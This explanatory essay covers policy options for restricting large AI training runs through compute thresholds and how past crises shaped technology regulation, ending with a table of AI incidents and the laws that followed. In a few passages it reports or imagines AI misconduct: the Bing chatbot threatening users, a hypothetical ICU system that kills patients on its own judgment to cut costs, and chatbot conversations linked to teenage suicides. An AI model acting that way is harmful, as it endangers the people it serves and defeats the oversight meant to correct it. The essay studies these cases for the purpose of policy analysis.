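# Restricting large AI training runs: the policy options, and how crises have changed AI policy

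## Training runs, compute and the kinds of restriction

Restrictions on AI training limit or forbid the computation used to produce an AI model. They are the strongest of a range of policies that starts with only asking companies to report what they are building and ends with forbidding some models before anyone has made them. Many of the proposals, and some laws, are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its threshold at 10^26. How far governments go may depend on events as much as on arguments. Accidents and scandals have changed the regulation of older technologies, and they have begun to happen with AI too.

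### What a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed pattern of calculation. In a training run, computers feed the model text in small units called tokens (a word or a piece of a word), compare its predictions with the real text, and adjust the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

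For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, explains the 6 in *Estimation*. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same data twice, its tokens count twice. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

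Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of similar size, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Another way to calculate the same total is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent. Nvidia H100 chips peak at just under 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the example run would occupy about 10,500 of them for 100 days.

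A developer knows all these quantities, but outsiders often do not. Epoch AI grades each of its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch AI named 22 more that it believed fell below that level but could not rule out. A law with a compute threshold therefore relies on the developer's own figures or on the records of whoever owns the chips.

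### Why regulators count compute

The basic reason for restricting training runs by compute is that compute roughly tracks a model's ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. Many other quantities track ability too, but a developer can calculate compute before the run begins, because large runs require planning how many chips to use and for how long, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test.

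Compute also comes from scarce, bulky equipment. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the chips are in large data centres. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, which makes outside checks easier to accept.

Few firms have enough compute for the largest runs. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chip time at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and experiments. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the largest run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For many newer models, nobody outside the company knows the figure. Between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest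 work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion. A threshold at this level spares universities, hospitals and most start-ups. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a good deal of capable hardware lies outside the companies a regulator would think of first.

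### The options, from reporting to a ban

A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, but not what the rule requires. A rule that applies above 10^26 operations could require developers to file a form, or it could ban the training run.

| Option | Who must act, and when | What the state can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The developer tells an agency about a large run, before it starts or soon after | Nothing; it can fine a developer that stays silent |
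| Published safety plan | The developer publishes how it will handle dangerous capabilities, usually before release, and keeps to it | Nothing in advance; it can penalise a missing, false or broken plan |
| Required testing | The developer or an outside tester examines the model, usually before release | Nothing, unless the law also sets a pass mark |
| Release licence | The developer applies when the model is finished | Permission to offer the model to others |
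| Training licence | The developer applies before the run | Permission to start the run |
| Training cap | Every developer keeps each run under a legal maximum, at all times | Every run above the maximum, with no application to consider |
| Moratorium | Every developer of the covered kind halts on a set date | All covered runs, until a deadline passes or a condition is met |
| Permanent ban | Every developer of the covered kind stops for good | All covered runs, until the legislature repeals the law |

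The biggest step is from testing to licensing. A developer that has filed its report, published its plan and run its tests may go ahead even if officials dislike the results. Under a licence, it must wait until it has persuaded the agency to approve the run. A cap prohibits any run above a fixed amount of compute, without officials weighing the evidence about the particular model.

The ranking is rough because a policy's strictness depends on its terms. A cap far above the largest present run would stop nobody, while a training licence with conditions that no developer can meet is in effect a ban. A moratorium can also become a ban if it ends only when scientists reach an agreement they are unlikely to reach. A cap can rise on a schedule to slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it, which is called pacing in the AI debate.

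### Training, release, internal use and chips

Licences for release and licences for training differ in scope as well as timing. A release licence governs what a company offers to others, whether as a paid service or by publishing the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then copy and run). It leaves the company free to use the model internally. This matters because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, is one of the outcomes people fear most and requires no release. To limit internal use, a government would have to know what a company's own computers are running from day to day.

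Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it is much easier to restrict training than to restrict a finished model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours halting the development of more powerful AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on only a few. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody has a method for proving to another government that every copy is gone, so a model too dangerous to exist is easiest to stop before it is trained.

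This argument depends on guessing correctly which runs will produce such a model, and a government has to guess before anyone can test the model. If the government is mainly worried about misuse by customers, a release licence costs less and is based on better evidence.

Limits on chips apply even earlier, governing who may buy the hardware, in which countries, and whether the owner must disclose its location. On their own, they apply whether the chips are used for weather forecasting or a weapons program. Barnett treats them as support for a training cap, under which governments would gather large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the cap easier to get round, while people could keep using existing models.

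### Where the threshold fails

Training compute is a crude proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of loose correlations, from compute to prediction error, from error to capability, and from capability to risk. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Image, video and text models also need very different amounts of compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advises the state's governor, also objects that compute does not show how many people will use a model, or for what.

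Better algorithms and better data further weaken the link between compute and capability, because they cut the compute that a given capability takes. How fast is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews one estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute required halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the yearly fall at sixtyfold. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, these three central estimates imply that it would take 10^25 FLOP after about 28, 12 and 7 months respectively.

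Meanwhile, rising spending on compute pushes more models over any fixed threshold. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold that nobody updates therefore covers a growing number of models that may by then be ordinary, and it misses smaller models that can do what once required a very large one.

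Some evidence suggests that the erosion is slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A group with a small cluster would therefore gain little from such changes, which helps the case for thresholds. But this is weak evidence on which to base a law, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, the paper extrapolates to 10^23, and the experiments did not measure the effect of better data, which may account for much of the progress.

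Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide what compute to count. After the main run, or pretraining, developers now let the model attempt tasks and reward successful attempts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended not counting any such later training, since it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14 percent in the language models they knew of. That advice is now outdated. The coding-software company Cursor states in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it spent more compute on later training than had gone into the base model. For its successor, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own later training at 85 percent of the total. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. Epoch AI's *AI software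 progress* reports that GPT-5 even took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. The trend may well continue, since *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to both stages and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total compute budget.

A legislature can deal with most of this by counting the compute used at every stage, as a recital to the EU's AI Act suggests. It still has to specify whose compute counts when one company builds on another's model. For example, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If each company counts only the compute it used itself, both can stay under a threshold that the finished model's total compute exceeds.

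Changing how training compute is counted will not cover the compute used when people run a model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and do better with more time. Epoch AI's review of software progress estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that such methods can change a model's risks a great deal without changing its training compute, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half to run its models. Barnett responds that if a model needs a very large amount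 of compute in use to become dangerous, it may have to run on big clusters, which his scheme would monitor anyway. That monitoring would not help with a model that is dangerous when run on a few chips.

Finally, distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets one developer benefit from another's training run. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A compute threshold that covered the original model could easily miss the distilled copy. But someone has to train the stronger model first, so a limit on the largest runs also limits what others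 can copy. For models below that limit, the remedy depends more on how they are released, since a laboratory can only distil a model it can access.

### Adjustable lines, capability tests and rules for companies

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these faults but argue that the number should only be a first filter. Heim and Koessler would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, then base the developer's obligations on tests of the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic, but say that if governments use compute at all, it may work best this way. They also want regulators to have the power to change the threshold and, if necessary, replace the measure. It would not be obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but regulators might also need to raise it if models near it prove harmless or if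 small firms that cannot afford the paperwork enter the field.

Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but Bommasani and colleagues doubt that there is yet agreement on which tests to trust. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions about which risks are acceptable. That rule is easy to follow when crossing a compute threshold means a report and some tests, because the developer of a harmless model then loses only time and money. A training cap breaks the rule by design. Barnett would break it knowingly, because by the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model exists and someone may have copied it. Whether someone accepts a cap based on such a crude number or finds it wasteful depends on how likely they think a single run is to produce something that no later rule can contain.

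Another response is to regulate companies instead of models. A law could cover any firm that spends more than a set amount on AI research in a year, whatever the size of its individual runs. Spending data partly support this approach. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese firms Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest was spent on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A company-wide rule would cover all of this, along with reinforcement learning and internal use.

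Bommasani and colleagues warn against the usual measures of company size, such as headcount. Anthropic and OpenAI are small by that standard, DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build an influential model, and a headcount rule would cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A rule based on AI spending would exclude those companies but still miss capable followers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, compared with $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax in the periods that Denain and Wu examined. A $1 billion threshold would have covered OpenAI but neither of the others, although MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint.

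## How crises changed the regulation of older technologies

Legislators can have a workable rule for years before they have the votes to pass it. Political scientists cite sudden disasters as a major reason such delays end. Many people who want limits on AI training likewise expect an accident to bring about the limits that argument has not. Past shocks in medicine, nuclear power, banking and biology give them some support. Disasters have often changed the law, but usually through a rule that someone had already drafted, and only occasionally through a ban.

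### Three theories of sudden change

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known account of how major policy change becomes possible in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. Kingdon describes three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some conditions as problems and ignore others. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is available and politicians have a reason to adopt it. Usually someone, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, has to bring the three streams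 together.

If Kingdon is right, laws passed after a crisis will mostly contain old ideas, because nobody has time to develop new ones. Many crises should also pass without producing a law. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most policy windows close before anyone uses them, often because attention has moved to another problem. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, likewise treats reaching the agenda and being adopted as separate hurdles. Evidence against the theory would include a run of major laws whose content nobody had proposed before the crisis, or crises that produced laws whatever the politics of the day. In practice the theory is hard to refute, because a researcher who knows that a law passed can nearly always find a proposal and a favourable mood in the years before it.

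In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. Interest groups may mobilise afterwards, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Attention should rise within about two years of such an event. Evidence against the theory would include an event with all these features that left the agenda unchanged, or a slow, scattered harm that raised attention just as fast.

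Birkland has since become more cautious, and in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) calls the theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that nobody can tell how strong an event's effect is until afterwards. The early work implied that disasters teach governments about the real problem. In the later version, a large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its aims. The event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not guarantee change.

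Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied long stretches of history instead of single events. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that policy stays nearly still for years and then changes a great deal at once. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) trace this pattern to limited attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so small communities of specialists handle the rest. Such a community resists change when one interest dominates it and the public views its work favourably. When public opinion of that work worsens, newcomers get involved, each change leads to others, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. The institutions that replace it may last long after the public has lost interest.

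Baumgartner and colleagues tested the theory on annual changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances, these changes should form a bell curve. Instead, there were far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones than a bell curve would contain. The researchers write that they would have to question whether the theory applies to budgets if some levels of the budget or some periods had no sudden jumps. But the pattern does not show that crises cause the jumps. The researchers compare policy to a sandpile, where a landslide may follow a heavy blow or just the slow addition of grains. The theory therefore gives reason to expect abrupt changes, but it can't be used to predict when they will happen or in which direction.

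### What past shocks produced

| Shock | What existed beforehand | Delay | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Stalled plans for federal aid to education; a small aeronautics agency | 4 to 11 months | A military research agency, NASA, and money for science teaching |
| Thalidomide, in the US news from July 1962 | A drug bill that grew out of Senate hearings begun in 1959 | 3 months | Drugs need proof that they work, and official approval, before sale |
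| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 (no disaster) | Nothing; scientists proposed a pause themselves | 23 months | Safety conditions on federally funded research |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Calls for better reactor safety and for a halt to new reactors | 9 to 17 months | Stricter training, inspection and emergency planning |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | International talks on limiting CFCs | 28 months | A falling cap on CFC production and use |
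| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Voluntary guidelines on warning and assistance | 5 months | Two conventions on warning and assistance |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil-spill bills blocked for 14 years | 17 months | Liability for spills and double hulls for tankers |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | International capital rules; a 2007 plan for a consumer finance agency | 22 months | The Dodd-Frank Act and stricter capital rules |
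| Covid-19, from early 2020 | A US review system for risky virus research | Over 5 years | A halt to some US research funding; a pandemic treaty without enforcement |

Thalidomide fits Kingdon's account best. The sedative, sold in Europe from 1957, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it, but Richardson-Merrell, the company hoping to sell it in America, had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials on about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising. In July 1962, as the resulting bill was losing momentum, he alerted the press to thalidomide. Both houses of Congress passed a revised bill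 unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

The 1962 US drug law required companies to prove that a drug worked before they sold it. This requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The scandal mostly determined when Congress acted, though the FDA added provisions to prevent a repeat, and the final law left out Senator Kefauver's measures on drug prices. Under the old law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, but the new law made the company wait for approval. Replacing a duty to report or test an AI model with a requirement for a release licence would be the same change.

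The Exxon Valdez oil spill and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had very different effects. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The spilled oil was highly visible, on wildlife and on a coast that Americans thought of as wilderness, and the outrage ended Congress's long deadlock. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, though about 140,000 people left the area. Birkland links the accident's less concrete results to the lack of comparable visible damage and to the already bitter argument over nuclear power.

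The reactor accident is still the more instructive of the two for a debate about halting AI training. A presidential commission discussed a moratorium on new reactor construction, but no version won a majority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new full-power operating licence until August 1980, and it rewrote the rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Within nine months of the accident, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The government never banned new reactors, but it approved none between 1978 and 2012. The accident alone does not explain this, because utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

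Public opinion had also moved early. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in their book proposal *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, describe how Americans went from expecting electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1955 to regarding nuclear power as dangerous two decades later. In 1976, three years before the Three Mile Island accident, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste. The government never has, so the moratorium became a lasting ban.

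Chernobyl produced international law faster than any other case here. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. By September, states had adopted two conventions, one requiring them to warn each other of accidents that could cross borders and the other setting out how to ask for and provide help. They moved this quickly largely because both Cold War blocs belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985. But the conventions did not limit building or running reactors, and states took another eight years to adopt a binding convention on reactor safety.

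Some countries did give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, and the country's last reactors closed by 1990. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months and set closing dates for the rest. It had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended the deadlines only the year before the accident. Other countries kept their reactors, and the international response was a non-binding action plan. Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, so the size of the accident does not explain the different responses. German opponents of nuclear power had spent decades building a movement and had already written the phase-out law.

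In 2008 the banking system failed in many rich countries at once. Chatham House, a London policy institute, attributes the strong response to harm that all the major economies shared, a cause that experts understood, and central banks and finance ministries with the authority to act. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. One of the act's main creations was a consumer finance agency that the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. International regulators agreed on stricter capital rules and began scoring the largest banks, automatically imposing extra requirements on those above a set score. Chatham House also notes that, because governments acted through existing bodies, poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

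These reforms lasted, though lawmakers later changed parts of them. A numerical threshold, which is easy to write into law during a crisis, is just as easy to change once the public stops paying attention. Dodd-Frank applied its stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion.

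### Acceleration, dispute and a pause without a disaster

Shocks can also lead a government to speed up a technology. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. Within a year the United States had set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency for military research, created NASA, and passed the National Defense Education Act to pay for science, mathematics and language teaching. Federal aid to education had been stuck in Congress for years, and its supporters got it through by presenting it as defence. Sputnik opened a policy window with all the usual parts, but the public saw the problem as a lack of technology. Kingdon's theory explains Sputnik and thalidomide equally well, so it does not predict the direction of change.

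In 1974 biologists paused some of their own research, though no accident had occurred. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in June 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested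 that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

Asilomar, which advocates of an AI pause often cite, shows that a pause can work before anybody is hurt, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The scientists who saw the danger were doing the experiments themselves. Few laboratories had the technique, most relied on the same public funders, and hardly any commercial money was at stake. The halt was also narrow and ended with a meeting. The organisers left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, which made agreement easier. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to private companies but passed none.

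In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. Nobody died, but that October the White House stopped new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. Scientists had been arguing about such experiments since 2011. The government lifted the halt in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

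The Covid-19 pandemic followed, with more than 7 million recorded deaths and, by estimates that Chatham House cites, 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Scientists and governments still dispute whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident. An executive order did not halt US federal funding again for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until May 2025. The same month, the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement has no means of enforcement, the United States is not taking part, and members put off settling the rules for sharing virus samples. Minor accidents with a known cause had led to a research halt within months, but a similar halt took five years after a catastrophe whose cause is disputed. The comparison is imperfect, since both halts came from the White House and a change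 of president also affected the timing, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that bigger disasters lead to stronger rules.

The best precedent for a training cap may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the production and use of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Industry resisted for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The hole had not visibly harmed anyone, but it made the danger easy to picture. By then governments had signed a framework treaty through the UN's environment programme. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support limits because it expected to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol's first targets were modest but could be tightened later, and it restricted trade with countries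 that did not join. It has since eliminated about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990. A cap on AI training would also need monitoring and some way to deal with countries that did not join, but AI companies have no substitute product to sell instead of more capable models.

### Common conditions and missing cases

In nearly every case that led quickly to a binding rule, somebody had already drafted much of the rule, a body with the legal power and expertise to carry it out existed, and people broadly agreed on the cause of the crisis. Chatham House draws a similar list from the financial crisis, Covid-19 and WannaCry, a 2017 computer attack that hit more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It adds that reforms last only if enough of the powerful parties gain from keeping them. DuPont gained from keeping them, and so did the nuclear operators who feared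 that one bad plant would discredit all the others.

Governments mostly responded to these crises by making the activity safer, through approval, inspection, training, liability or capital reserves. They capped or ended it where a substitute was available, as with CFCs, or where a strong movement had already sought to end it, as with nuclear power in Germany. The research halts are a partial exception, and were easy to impose because the government only had to stop funding the work. Sputnik was the only case in which the technology's main users thought it essential to beating a rival state, and there the government accelerated development.

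This evidence has a serious selection problem. Writers on AI policy tend to study crises that people still talk about, and those are mostly the ones that changed something. Cairney and Zahariadis believe that most policy windows close unused, and these leave few traces. The Columbine school shooting of 1999 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, yet Congress passed no major gun law after it. The Ebola outbreak of 2014 brought calls for better international coordination but no new treaty. The WannaCry cyberattack led to reforms in Britain, where it disrupted hospitals, but to very little international regulation.

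A fairer test would list every event in a given field that met Birkland's definition, including the forgotten ones, and follow each for several years. It would also count the laws that passed without a crisis. The budget study by Baumgartner and colleagues avoids the problem by including every year and every category, but it doesn't show which changes came from a shock. Until someone runs the fairer test, the shared conditions are best read as factors that have helped. A crisis that meets them all could still lead to no new regulation, and nobody knows how often that happens.

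### The dispute over AI warning shots

In AI safety, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that might persuade people to act on larger risks. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says many researchers think harmful incidents or near misses will be necessary before strict and costly measures become politically possible. Chatham House argues that it will probably take a major disruption to break the deadlock over international rules. Some industry leaders make their support conditional on more evidence, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

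Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers it a fantasy that a disaster would win campaigners public support without any work on their part. Elmore imagines an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it has judged that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The deaths would be reported one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a faulty software update, and lawyers would offer whatever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have moved on or accepted another explanation. Elmore concludes that campaigners have to teach people beforehand how AI could become dangerous, so that they recognise an incident for what it is. Elmore already had firm views about what a computer able to hold a conversation would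 mean, and so recognised the significance of ChatGPT's release in 2022 and left a job in another field to campaign.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a more basic objection, that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw after seeing a machine misbehave without doing much damage. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. Some people saw a sign of worse to come, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft soon patched. Gwern argues that early failures will nearly always look clumsy, because a system that could do serious harm would have caused a disaster instead of a warning. A near miss can even reassure people, because nothing bad happened. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that staff had learned to ignore a string of earlier near misses.

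The older cases support Gwern more clearly than Elmore. Americans did not need to understand pharmacology to react to thalidomide, or marine biology to react to the Exxon Valdez, because the harm was plain and had one obvious source. After Three Mile Island, however, both sides of the nuclear debate could feel confirmed. Opponents pointed to a meltdown that experts had called very unlikely, while supporters pointed out that the reactor building had held and nobody had died. Elmore's warning applies best where the cause is obscure, as it was with Covid-19. AI incidents may often be of this kind, since investigators would have to separate the model's own behaviour from its owner's settings, the user's instructions and any outside attack. If so, good records and independent investigators may matter as much as public education. Some safety advocates also think the 2026 breach of the AI company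 Hugging Face would have moved the public more if the victim had been a hospital or an airport.

Others focus less on how the public interprets an incident than on what governments and companies have prepared. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what they will do if a given event happens. Companies might post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The proposal draws partly on experiments in which people contribute money to prevent a simulated climate disaster. When they do not know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. Seeing each other's plans might restore some confidence. Mengesha concedes that companies have reasons to resist, because vague commitments leave them freer to negotiate and compete.

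Past shocks support this emphasis on preparation, but anyone can prepare. Kefauver's staff already had a bill on drug prices and advertising, and supporters of federal education spending had theirs ready when Sputnik launched. After an AI disaster, one group may bring Congress a draft training cap, another a plan for incident reports, and a third a programme to outbuild China. A cap drafted in advance would be available, but Congress might find another bill more attractive. Some engineers value accidents for their technical lessons. Aircraft investigators use the exact details of a crash to learn how to prevent the next one, and on this view AI incidents will mainly lead to technical fixes and narrow rules.

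Some campaigners think governments could be moved to restrict AI without a disaster. They argue that concern about AI has grown for fifteen years without one, especially quickly in 2026, and that job losses might add to the pressure. They also think AI differs from drugs or oil tankers because a single failure could kill everyone, including the politicians who would have to act. Recombinant DNA and the ozone treaty show that governments and scientists can restrain a technology before many people are hurt. Nuclear weapons, the campaigners' favourite comparison, are a less encouraging example. British and American leaders understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and this led them to build it. In 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms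 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

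## AI incidents and the narrow laws they produced, 2018–2026

AI systems have contributed to deaths, wrongful debts and sexual abuse with identifiable victims. Governments have responded to most of the best-known cases by restricting particular uses, such as driving on public roads or publishing fake nude images, but none of these responses has limited AI training.

Each delay in the table runs from the incident to the first binding decision about the technology.

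| Incident | Response | Delay | What already existed | What the response covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018 | Governor halts Uber's tests, 26 March 2018 | 8 days | State authority over its roads, but no safety reporting | One company's road tests |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in the national press from September 2018 | Fine on the tax authority, December 2021 | Over 3 years | Data protection law | Use of nationality to select claims for checks |
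| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits, 24 October 2023 | 22 days | A permit system with a power to suspend | One company's driverless cars |
| Sexual deepfakes of school pupils, such as those found on 2 October 2023 | Take It Down Act, signed 19 May 2025 | 19 months | Many state laws and a federal right to sue; bill from June 2024 | Publishing such images, and removing them on request |
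| Robocalls in a cloned Biden voice, 21 January 2024 | Ruling by the US telecoms regulator, 8 February 2024 | 18 days | A 1991 law on robocalls, and an open inquiry | AI voices in calls made without consent |
| Teenage suicides after chatbot conversations, from February 2024 | California's SB 243, signed 13 October 2025 | 19 months | No specific law; bill from January 2025 | How companion chatbots treat minors and suicidal users |
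| Grok's sexualised images of real people, from 29 December 2025 | EU ban, signed 8 July 2026, applying from 2 December 2026 | 6 months, or 11 until it applied | Platform law, and a pending bill to amend the AI Act | Supplying or using AI systems to make such images |
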